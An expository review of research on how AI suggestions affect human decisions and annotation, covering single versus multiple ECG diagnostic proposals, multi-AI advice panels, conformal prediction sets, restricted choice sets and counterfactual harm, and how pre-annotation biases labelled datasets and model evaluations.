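Most machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, also suggest a diagnosis. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, tested whether doctors would do better with several. Thirty junior doctors at a Czech hospital, half of them training in cardiology, read the same 100 tracings three times, with four-week gaps between rounds. That gave 9,000 readings:

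- In one round, they had no suggestion and wrote their own diagnosis.
- In another, they had one suggestion, which was wrong for half of the tracings. They could confirm it or write their own.
- In the final round, they had four suggestions and had to pick one. The right diagnosis was always among them.

The doctors accepted nearly 90% of the correct single suggestions. The cardiology trainees also accepted 30.7% of the wrong ones and the other doctors 42.3%, though the difference between the groups was not significant. The odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong single suggestion, 4.43 times as high with four suggestions, and 10.87 times as high with a correct single suggestion.

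Novotny and colleagues conclude that machines should probably offer several diagnoses, because a list counters anchoring. The experiment's design only weakly supports this advice. The list always included the right diagnosis, while the single suggestion was right half the time, which would favour the list even if format had no effect on how people think. Guessing from the list would have been right a quarter of the time, and doctors always saw the list last, after reading each tracing twice. The experiment also could not show what happens when a list lacks the right diagnosis.

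When the right diagnosis was shown, the doctors did better with one suggestion than with four, much as people did with the easy distorted photographs. If accuracy with a correct suggestion is taken as 89%, the odds ratios imply about 42% with a wrong one, 50% with none and 76% with four. A single suggestion would then have to be right about 73% of the time to match the list. That list always included the right diagnosis, which is unrealistic. These percentages are approximate because the odds ratios also adjust for experience and confidence.

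A later paper, *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), analyses 9,000 readings from the same design, apparently the same data. It reports that accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" in the two groups when the suggestion was wrong. Drops that large make sense compared with correct suggestions, but not compared with unaided reading, since an odds ratio of 1.40 can't produce a relative fall of more than 29%. Wrong suggestions did reduce accuracy, but much of the reported drop is the lost benefit of a correct suggestion.

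There is little direct evidence that the list made doctors think harder. Novotny and colleagues point out that confidence matched accuracy most closely when cardiology trainees had four suggestions. But the correlation was only 0.23, compared with 0.21 when they had none. Among the other doctors, it fell from 0.21 to 0.18. The researchers did not record how long the readings took.

### Advice from several AIs

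People can also get suggestions from several AIs, which may all suggest the same thing. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this with yes-or-no predictions. Participants in Japan judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They gave an initial answer, read the advice and reasoning of one, three or five AIs, then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

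There were only two possible answers, so extra AIs added evidence about which one was right, whereas a longer list adds options. Three AIs gave better results than one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not significantly better results in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect on people than the number of AIs did. The figures below are for panels of three:

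| Behaviour | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AIs' answer when all three agreed | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority when one AI dissented | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right answer when a majority was wrong and one AI dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the pattern partly to pressure to conform, but following a unanimous panel is often good judgement. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, they are right in

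$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 93\%$$

of the cases where they all agree, and in only 70% of the cases where they split two to one. People should therefore follow a unanimous panel more readily, even though they will be misled on the rare occasions when it is wrong. The AIs in this experiment learned from the same data, so their errors were probably not independent and their agreement meant less than the formula suggests. The same is true of commercial models with similar training, and users have no easy way to tell how much a second opinion adds.

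The evidence for social pressure is weaker. Participants rated the AIs low on pushiness, averaging between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those ratings were significantly related to switching in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, the reoffending task with five AIs. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others said they were simply counting votes. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed them.

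With five AIs, one dissenter significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. When the panel split three to two, people switched to the majority in only 21% to 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones in any task.

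## Lists that vary in length and lists that limit the choice

A fixed list of ten options can be too long when the model is nearly certain and too short when it is close to guessing, as Zhang and colleagues' image experiment showed. A prediction set deals with both problems by changing length from case to case. Some designers also prevent people from giving any answer outside the set.

### Building a prediction set

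Conformal prediction is the usual method for building prediction sets. It works with any trained model that gives each label a number for how likely it is, even if those numbers are unreliable as probabilities. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the most common version, which has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ examples with known answers that the model did not train on.
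2. Score each one by how badly the model did on it. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in place $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold (the brackets mean "round up").
4. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and include each one at or below the threshold.

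The set then contains the right label with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, on average.

Suppose "dc" in a medical note has four possible labels: discontinue, discharge, Doctor of Chiropractic, and direct current, which is used to shock a heart back into rhythm. Also suppose that, in nine held-out notes, a model assigned the right label these probabilities: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10. Each note's score is 1 minus that probability. For 80% coverage, $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$. The eighth-lowest score is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25.

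| New note | Discontinue | Discharge | Chiropractic | Direct current | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 3 |

For 90% coverage, the threshold moves to the ninth score, and the list includes any label with a probability of at least 0.10. Note A still has one label, but B now has three and C has all four. For 95%, $k$ is 10, but nine examples give only nine scores, so the method can guarantee that coverage only by including every label every time.

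If the new note comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Eight of those places are at or below the threshold. This proof holds even for a poor model, but a poor model will usually need longer sets to reach the same coverage.

### Where the guarantee stops

The 80% is an average over many notes and many possible choices of the held-out examples. It does not mean that the set for note B has an 80% chance of being right. For example, a method with 95% average coverage could have 99% coverage on nine-tenths of the notes and 59% on the rest. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe these sets as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. Some versions approximate this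 guarantee for groups chosen in advance, but they need more examples.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones. If a hospital calibrates a tool on cardiology notes and then uses it on a cancer ward, the stated coverage may no longer hold. Experimenters can cause the same problem by the way they choose test cases. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) make this objection to an earlier study by Babbar and colleagues, who picked images to highlight the AI's mistakes.

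### Sets compared with lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 online participants, 50 in each of nine groups. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. They worked with no aid, with the model's top three labels, or with a conformal prediction set. The researchers told participants the coverage, showed them the right answer after each response, and let them choose labels the AI hadn't suggested.

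The researchers calibrated the sets to match the coverage of the lists. The sets' coverage was slightly lower on the test cases, but people still did better with them on every task. The last column gives the effect size, the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Coverage, list of three | Coverage, set | Average labels in a set | Effect size, set over list |
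|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

In the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists, an effect of 0.4. All three differences were statistically significant. But sets made people clearly faster only in the names task.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from sets with only one label. When the researchers repeated the emotions task with sets averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but fewer sets had just one label. In the objects task, replacing a weak model with a better one helped people who saw sets much more than people who saw lists, because the lists always had three labels, even when the model was almost certain.

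The comparison put the fixed list at a disadvantage, however, because Cresswell and colleagues did not show the model's order of preference or its confidence scores, so the list was not a ranked option list in the usual sense. People who saw a set with one label could guess that the model was confident, but people who saw three unranked labels couldn't tell when the model gave one of them 97%. Zhang and colleagues did nearly the reverse, showing confidence scores with the fixed list but not with the prediction set, and the set's overall lead was only two percentage points. The tasks and list lengths also differed, so the scores may not explain the smaller lead. Even so, the trial by Cresswell and colleagues shows only that varying the length helps when people have no other clue to the model's confidence. Most real tools rank their suggestions, and the trial did not test a ranked list.

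People given sets also chose from them about as often as the stated coverage would suggest. For objects, they did so 95% of the time, compared with a stated coverage of 94%. People given lists of three chose from them 97% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length may help people see when to trust the AI. That is possible, but people could easily match the overall rate by accident. Someone who chooses outside the set 5% of the time may be doing so when the set contains the right answer.

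People also showed some sign of over-acceptance. For objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people given sets tended to do worse than people given no aid. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than people using its sets. For emotions, it was right 67.2% of the time.

### What should a person do with a set?

Hullman and colleagues use the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. Suppose her aid shows the set {melanoma, psoriasis}. If she had reliable probabilities instead, she could weigh the risk of missing a melanoma against the burden of an unnecessary referral. The set alone doesn't show which condition is more likely, so there is no single best way for her to use it.

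Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the AI's set, while others used the set to narrow down what they looked for. Hullman and colleagues add that people might use the set less carefully, for example by treating every label in it as equally likely.

One of their examples shows how a set could discourage someone from looking further. A person thinks A has a 1/2 chance of being right, B 1/3 and C 1/6. She then sees the set {B, C}, with 95% coverage. If she takes the 95% to apply to this set, she cuts A from 50% to 5% and divides the rest between B and C in their old proportions, giving B about 63% and C about 32%. Searching for evidence for A now looks like a waste of time. But 95% is an average, and coverage may be much lower on cases like this one.

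Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that someone who knows only the set and its coverage, and wants the best guaranteed result, should choose the action whose worst outcome across the labels in the set is least bad. The doctor would follow up as if the patient had melanoma. The rule is little use to an annotator, who has to name one label. If every wrong label counts equally, the worst outcome is the same whichever label she picks from a set of two or more.

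The guarantee also doesn't account for information that the expert has and the model lacks. For example, a patient may have told the doctor that the mark changed shape last month. The stated coverage is an average over all patients, and coverage may be quite different for patients with that history. If the doctor has no such information, Hullman and colleagues would expect automating the diagnosis to produce the best decisions, though a hospital may want a doctor involved for liability reasons. The doctor's extra information is therefore the strongest reason to keep her in charge, but it is also a reason to doubt that the coverage figure applies to her decision.

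Later work has tried to connect prediction sets more closely to decisions. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives both the best action for a given set and the best sets for someone who acts that way, assuming the least favourable data the coverage guarantee allows. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that conformal methods have had limited practical impact because a prediction is almost never the end goal. People usually need to control how prediction errors affect their decisions.

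### Forbidding answers outside the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, go further and require people to choose from the set. They argue that if people may choose outside it, good results depend on their knowing when to do so, which researchers have struggled to teach. A longer set omits the right answer less often but makes the choice harder. If people must choose from the set, the designer can control this trade-off directly by trying different thresholds and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy.

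The experiment used 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories and had 2,751 online participants, who gave 194,407 answers. In the strict version, people could choose only from the listed categories. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any remaining category. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI's first choice was right 84.8%. Accuracy was higher in the strict version than in the lenient one at every competitive threshold.

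This may seem odd, since the lenient version only adds freedom. The four-term model used earlier for lists helps explain it. A strict system sets $q$, the chance of searching elsewhere, to zero, so it can win only by raising $s$, the chance of picking the right answer when the set contains it:

$$c\,(s_{\text{strict}} - s_{\text{lenient}}) > (1-c) \cdot q \cdot f$$

Requiring people to choose from the list can raise $s$, their chance of being right when the list contains the right answer. Anyone who chooses an option outside such a list is certain to be wrong, and the restriction gives them another chance. If the list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and people free to look outside it would find a missing answer 40% of the time, $s$ has to rise by only about 2 percentage points to offset the correct answers that the restriction rules out.

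The restriction is much harder to justify at lower coverage. The full lists in Levy and colleagues' study of clinicians had 83% coverage, and the clinicians still found the right label for about half of the items where the list lacked it. Forbidding them to search would have lowered overall recall by about 8 points, and $s$ would have had to rise by about 10 points to make up for that.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation of the experiment. In the lenient version, people got fewer cases right when the set lacked the answer than they got wrong when the set contained it. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the restriction, because some of those errors were wrong choices from within the set, which a strict system also allows.

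The participants were also worse at the task than the AI and had no special knowledge of the photographs. The researchers want tests with professionals such as doctors. A specialist with knowledge the model lacks would have more to lose from a strict system.

### Errors caused by the restriction

When a strict set omits the right answer, the person will be wrong however much she knows. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count how often this happens to people who would otherwise have been right. They call it counterfactual harm. For one case it is

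$$h = 1 \text{ if the unaided answer is right and the set omits it, otherwise } 0$$

Suppose people alone get 760 of 1,000 images right, and strict sets raise that to 900. If the sets omit the right answer on 30 of the original 760, the harm rate is 3%, even though accuracy rises by 14 points. Average accuracy doesn't show these 30 errors, which users of the system could not have corrected. In the terms used for the other formats, the restriction raises accuracy by completely removing one kind of initiative.

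A designer can estimate the harm rate before releasing a tool by comparing people's unaided answers with the sets the tool would have shown them. This estimate assumes that a shorter set never makes someone miss an answer it still contains. No experiment can test that assumption for an individual, and a weaker assumption about averages gives only a range for the harm rate, often a wide one.

On the same kind of noisy photographs, every setting that actually restricted the choice caused some harm, and the most accurate settings caused more than a 1% limit would allow. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are. The measure counts all errors equally, but a hospital might reasonably refuse a system that prevents ten minor mistakes and forces a serious one.

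### Leaving out the most likely answer

Conformal prediction always adds labels in the order the model ranks them. De Toni and colleagues show that this can be a poor way to help someone who has to choose from the set. In their example, the probabilities of labels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the true label is 1, the expert guesses at random among the three. When it is 2 or 3, she is right 60% of the time and otherwise says 1.

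With all three labels available, her accuracy is

$$0.40 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.35 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.6 \approx 0.49$$

If the set is {2, 3}, she is right whenever the truth is 2 or 3, which is 60% of the time. Conformal prediction could never produce that set because the set omits the model's first choice. The example also shows that a set with lower coverage can give better accuracy, since {2, 3} is the better set even though it has only 60% coverage and makes her wrong every time the answer is 1.

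Finding the best set is intractable in general, so De Toni and colleagues use a greedy method. It adds whichever label most improves the expert's estimated accuracy, repeats this for the model's top one, top two, top three labels and so on, and keeps the best set it finds. The method needs a table of how often the expert confuses each label with every other label.

On the noisiest photographs, a simulated expert reached 87.4% accuracy with greedy sets and 86.0% with the best conformal sets. On the clearest photographs, both methods reached 95.7%. These gains are small and come from ideal conditions. The simulated expert made mistakes exactly as the method assumed, while real people's mistakes also depend on the particular photograph. Until someone tests the method on people, these results are mainly evidence that high coverage and good decision support can require different sets.

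### Narrowed choices in a wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested restricting people's options in a series of linked decisions. In their game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles, and on each turn the player picks one burning tile to put out. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the system greyed out those that scored too far below the best one. A setting called $\varepsilon$ controlled the allowed gap. At 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and near 0 only the highest-scoring tile remained.

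The researchers recruited 1,600 people, who played 16,000 games at many settings. Players did best when $\varepsilon$ was around 0.1, scoring 29.65% higher than people with a free choice and 2.31% higher than the AI agent playing alone.

The score essentially counts the tiles lost to the fire, so the percentages are easier to read as losses. If people playing freely lose 100 tiles over several games, people with narrowed choices lose about 70 and the AI alone loses about 72. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI, and the players' judgement added a little more. That addition may be slightly overstated, because the 2.31% is for the best of the many settings tried.

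No group saw the AI's recommended tiles while remaining free to pick others, so the study can't show whether the restriction itself helped or whether good advice alone would have worked as well. Omissions also matter less in this game because a tile greyed out on one turn may be available on the next, whereas a label missing from a strict set can never be chosen. The researchers describe the game as a toy task and call for tests on real tasks.

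### How long should a list be?

The studies above adjust length to the model's uncertainty or to people's accuracy. Reading a list also takes effort, and Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, include that in a mathematical model of online shopping. A shopper describes what she wants, an AI assistant recommends $n$ products, and she picks the best of them:

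$$\text{payoff} = \text{quality of the best product} - \lambda_s \ln n - \lambda_c I$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information in her description, and $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$ represent the effort of reading and describing. Because reading effort grows with the logarithm of $n$, going from one option to two adds as much effort as going from ten to twenty.

The best length depends on how the assistant chooses its recommendations. If it samples products according to how likely each is to be the user's favourite, it can be best for her to give a partial description and get a list of several, depending on how much effort describing and reading take. In an example where products vary in 15 ways, Dong and colleagues put the best length at 15 items, although the growth rate they quote gives nine or ten. If the assistant can give her description exactly the right weight, she should rely almost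 entirely on whichever activity takes less effort, either describing what she wants in detail and getting one recommendation, or saying nothing and reading a long list.

An annotator faces a similar choice when deciding whether to type more of a search term or read further down the results. But Dong and colleagues assume that the shopper always recognises the best product on the list, and they did not test the model on people. In the labelling experiments, people often passed over the right answer when it was on the screen. An annotator whose list lacks the right label also has nothing acceptable to choose, whereas a shopper can settle for the second-best headphones. A model for labelling tools would need to include both kinds of failure before designers could use it to choose a list length.

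## Pre-filled labels and the data they produce

In pre-annotation, the format matters for the dataset as well as for each decision. When a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, the harm usually falls on one patient, but an annotator who accepts one adds a wrong label to a dataset that other people may use to measure public opinion, test a model or train a new one.

### One set of AI labels, shown three ways

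In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 online crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the workers labelled 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. A codebook listed 20 themes, such as the influence of family and friends on health decisions, and any number could apply to a quotation. Five people labelled each quotation in each condition, and a theme counted as the crowd's choice if at least three of them picked it.

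OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had already proposed themes for every quotation. One group worked without seeing them. Three other groups saw the same proposals in different forms:

- a line of text after the quotation, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- coloured highlights on the proposed themes in the form itself

The line of text was closer to a single suggestion than to autofill, because the annotator had to enter the themes herself. It was not a ranked option list, because it gave the themes that GPT-4 had selected as applicable rather than rival answers to choose from. The highlighted version is harder to classify, because Schroeder and colleagues call it both "pre-highlighted" and "pre-filled", and Potato, the open-source annotation tool they used, can either display suggestions or fill them in. It was autofill if the boxes were already ticked,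 but a more prominent single suggestion if they were only coloured.

The main measure was the share of GPT-4's proposed themes that the crowd also chose:

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Without suggestions, 60% of GPT-4's proposals failed to win a majority, compared with 13 to 19% with suggestions. Text suggestions from Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, had a smaller effect, and the crowd chose 65% of them by majority.

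All five annotators agreed most often (38%) when the themes were highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that the interface affects how readily people adopt suggestions. But their significance test compares the 38% with the 8% for unaided annotators, not with the figures for the text versions. Those reached at least 28%, so most of the increase came from seeing the proposals in any form.

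The suggestions didn't save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without them, 78 or 79 with a line of text and 66 with highlights. All three aided groups also had to rate the suggestions for each quotation, which may explain why they were slower than the unaided group, but not why highlights took about 12 seconds less than text. People who read a line of text probably spent the extra time finding the matching boxes.

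People given suggestions were more confident in their answers and said they understood the task and the community better, with small to medium differences. The experiment also included test questions on which nearly all of an earlier group had agreed. People failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between conditions. So the suggestions made people more confident without measurably improving their understanding, although a subtle improvement would not have shown up with only two easy questions per person.

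### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Researchers often test a language model by comparing its labels with people's. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also gave, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model also gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{labels in both sets}}{\text{model's labels} + \text{people's labels}}$$

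A score of 1 means the two sets of labels are identical. GPT-4's average F1 score across the 20 themes was 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the human labels. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The effect varied a lot by theme. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for trust in community organisations but stayed at 0.81 for visions of life after the pandemic.

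These scores also allow a rough estimate of initiative. For every 100 themes that GPT-4 proposed, the unaided crowd chose 40. An F1 score of 0.47 then implies that the crowd chose about 70 themes in total, because

$$\frac{2 \times 40}{100 + 70} \approx 0.47$$

About 30 of those 70 were themes that GPT-4 had not proposed. With text suggestions, the same calculation gives between 24 and 33. The estimate mixes averages over quotations with averages over themes, so it could be quite inaccurate, but it doesn't show the large drop that Levy and colleagues found among clinicians. As with the pathologists who corrected pre-filled forms, the reason may be the form, which had seven questions about every quotation and listed all the possible themes.

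Suggestions can also make one model look better than another. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had five trained students at MIT label the grammar of 360 sentences, marking which word each word depends on and how. The study produced three answer keys. For one, a student labelled each sentence from scratch and another student reviewed the labels. For the other two, a student reviewed the output of a parser, a program that analyses grammar. Reviewers did not know whether the labels came from a person or a parser.

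| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's labels | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's labels | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each led by three or four points on the key made from its own output. A team that corrected Turbo's labels to save time and then used them to choose a parser would have chosen Turbo even though it was no better. Each parser also scored higher on the other's key than on the human one, because the two parsers produced some of the same labels.

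Social scientists use labels for another purpose, to measure how common a theme is. In the New York experiment, the unaided crowd applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only four quotations, making it the rarest of three personal motives in decisions about vaccination. With text suggestions, the crowd applied it to 19, and it tied for second. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two counts. The size of the increase is puzzling because GPT-4 itself used the label only 12 times, according to an appendix. People may have learned from the suggestions to apply the label more widely, or one of the counts may be wrong.

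### Mixed findings on speed and bias

Pre-annotation is much older than language models. "Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English: The Penn Treebank" (1993) reported that adding grammatical labels by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's labels, and produced twice as much disagreement between annotators and about 50% more errors.

*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) used the same texts to test how accurate the program needs to be. Two annotators marked each word's part of speech, sometimes by hand and sometimes by correcting the output of one of eight programs, whose accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 96.4%. By hand, they took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes for ten sentences. With the best program, both took about 2.5 minutes. A program with 81.6% accuracy saved almost as much time, and only the worst one made them significantly slower.

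The effect on quality depended on the annotator. The weaker annotator's score rose from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best program. The stronger annotator's score barely changed with the best program but fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the program that was 81.6% accurate. That drop is about 12 words, so it could partly be chance. But this annotator had already labelled the same sentences by hand, and the practice should have helped. The new errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without pre-annotation.

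The kind of error changed too. The stronger annotator made scattered mistakes by hand but systematic ones with the best program, such as marking past participles as adjectives, which the program itself often did. Systematic errors are worse for training a model, because scattered errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, while a model learns a false rule from repeated ones.

Every word in this task needed a label, so there was nothing to overlook. Fort and colleagues had reported a year earlier that pre-annotation did cause omissions when people had to find names in a text, because it kept them from noticing names the program had missed.

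Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, found that label suggestions had a large benefit for beginners. Twenty-one students labelled tweets by their attitude to government measures. The seven without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for the seven who had suggestions from a fixed model. Agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

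However, these figures come from 60 tweets in the model's training set. The model's suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them, compared with 68% accuracy on tweets kept out of its training. Only about two of the 60 suggestions were wrong, so the result shows that students benefit from very good suggestions but doesn't show whether they can resist bad ones. The students did reject more than a quarter of the suggestions they saw in the study.

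Experts, too, follow wrong suggestions. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (2023) tested specialists who decide how secret a document should be. Correct suggestions made them more accurate than without the tool, and wrong ones made them less accurate. The correct suggestions saved time in only one of two assessments. The specialists were more confident when they made the same error as the tool than when they rightly ignored its suggestion. A team that rechecks only low-confidence labels would therefore tend to miss these errors.

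Other projects report little harm. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, pre-annotation sped up the marking of personal details in 2,100 pathology reports, with little difference in quality. The paper warns that a poorer tool could lower quality.

### Why agreement rises

Agreement between annotators is the usual evidence that a dataset is reliable, but it is good evidence only if they work independently. Suppose two annotators each accept the AI's label without thinking on a random half of the items. Both will accept it on about a quarter of the items, and they will agree on all of those whether the label is right or wrong.

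Lingren and colleagues (2014) studied pre-annotation of clinical terms in medical trial announcements. Later researchers cite the study as finding no measurable bias among experts, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out that it measured quality by agreement, which complicates the reassuring result.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had 21 professional translators mark errors in German translations and then score each passage out of 100. The translators agreed with each other more when a program based on GPT-4 had already marked errors. They also submitted more error marks, an average of 1.63 per passage compared with 0.45 without the program. The program's own average was 1.51. Average scores fell from 81.8 to 76.7. Either the translators had overlooked most of the errors when working alone, or the pre-filled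 marks had made them too harsh.

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether translators would miss errors the program hadn't marked by planting nonsense in some translations and leaving it unmarked. Translators who had the program's marks caught 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for those who didn't. This is good evidence that translators with marks still look for errors themselves, at least for errors as blatant as "squirrels are never" in the middle of a sentence about a meeting. However, the marks did some harm to scoring. Unaided translators scored the spoiled version lower than the original 86% of the time, compared with 76% for aided translators.

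The researchers also note that when the program marked no errors in a passage, translators usually marked none either. They take this to confirm that the program misses little, but translators who had stopped looking would also have marked none. The planted errors make this second explanation less likely, though an independent check of the unmarked passages would be more convincing.

Time per passage fell modestly, from 58 seconds to 52. Time per error mark fell by more than half, mainly because there were many more marks.

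### When errors return as training data

Developers often train new models on AI labels that people have corrected. *Granular by design*, a paper on extracting medication details from clinical notes, describes a typical process. Clinical staff corrected automatic labels, a senior pharmacist reviewed their work, and the team added the labels to the training data. The team did not calculate agreement between the staff and the pharmacist, because the pharmacist corrected the staff's labels instead of labeling the notes independently. The team acknowledges this as a limitation.

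Any errors that reviewers miss become training data for the next model. Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied which errors people miss by asking 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves. Workers caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules for deciding which figures count.

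Suppose a model makes 100 digit errors and 100 rule errors, and 18 digit errors and 69 rule errors remain after one review. If a new model repeats exactly those errors and adds none, a second review leaves about 3 digit errors and 48 rule errors. The cycle has improved the model, reducing the total from 200 errors to 51, but 94% of the remaining errors are now rule errors, which reviewers rarely catch. A test based on the reviewed labels would count those errors as correct answers.

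These workers seem to have misunderstood the rules, so they may not have been deferring to the AI when they missed the rule errors. On one table, the AI's answer was right, but seeing why required knowing the rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. There was also no unaided group to show how often workers would have made the same errors alone. Still, some differences suggest that the format and workers' attitudes to AI mattered. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Workers who thought well of AI also let more errors through than sceptical workers did.

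Beck, Lee and colleagues tested a short version of the cycle directly. A third group of seven students had a model that retrained on each student's own labels after every ten tweets. If a student accepted wrong suggestions, the model could become more confident in them and suggest them again. After 40 labels, each student's model differed from the fixed one on ten or more tweets. But on average the students accepted about as many suggestions as the group with the fixed model, and the researchers found no general amplification of bias.

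The results varied considerably from student to student, and one round of 70 new tweets is a short test. The researchers also removed one student who had accepted nearly every suggestion in under a second. That was reasonable for building a good dataset, but it excluded the person most likely to feed the model's errors back to it.

### Does higher agreement mean better labels?

Agreement may also rise because the labels have improved. People overlook things, and an AI that points them out may bring everyone closer to the right answer.

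*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, supports this view. In the routine human annotations, precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often only about 0.5. A language model found some of the cases people missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgement. The figures come from cases where people and the model disagreed, so they probably understate how thorough the annotators were overall.

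The New York crowd may have overlooked themes in the same way, since each person had 20 boxes to consider for every quotation. Their unaided labels are a weak standard of truth, and unaided annotators in a preliminary test had shown only low to medium agreement. Schroeder and colleagues used the crowd's labels as the answer key, although the community workers who wrote the codebook had also labelled quotations from the conversations, and their labels could have provided an independent check.

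The F1 scores can't settle the matter. GPT-4 and Llama scored 0.62 when compared with each other. Suppose the aided labels were correct, and each model matched them at 0.79 and made its errors independently. The models should then match each other at roughly

$$0.79 \times 0.79 \approx 0.62$$

which is the actual figure. But each model would also score 0.79 if people had simply moved towards whichever suggestions they saw. To tell these apart, one could score GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen Llama's suggestions. If both groups had moved towards the truth, GPT-4 should still score about 0.79. If each group had moved towards its own model, the score should be lower.

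In the parser experiment, a parser gained about 2.5 points on average when the key came from students correcting its rival's output instead of from human labels, and a further gain of almost 4 points when they had corrected its own. Most of the gain therefore depended on which program the students had corrected, which is hard to explain by better labels alone.

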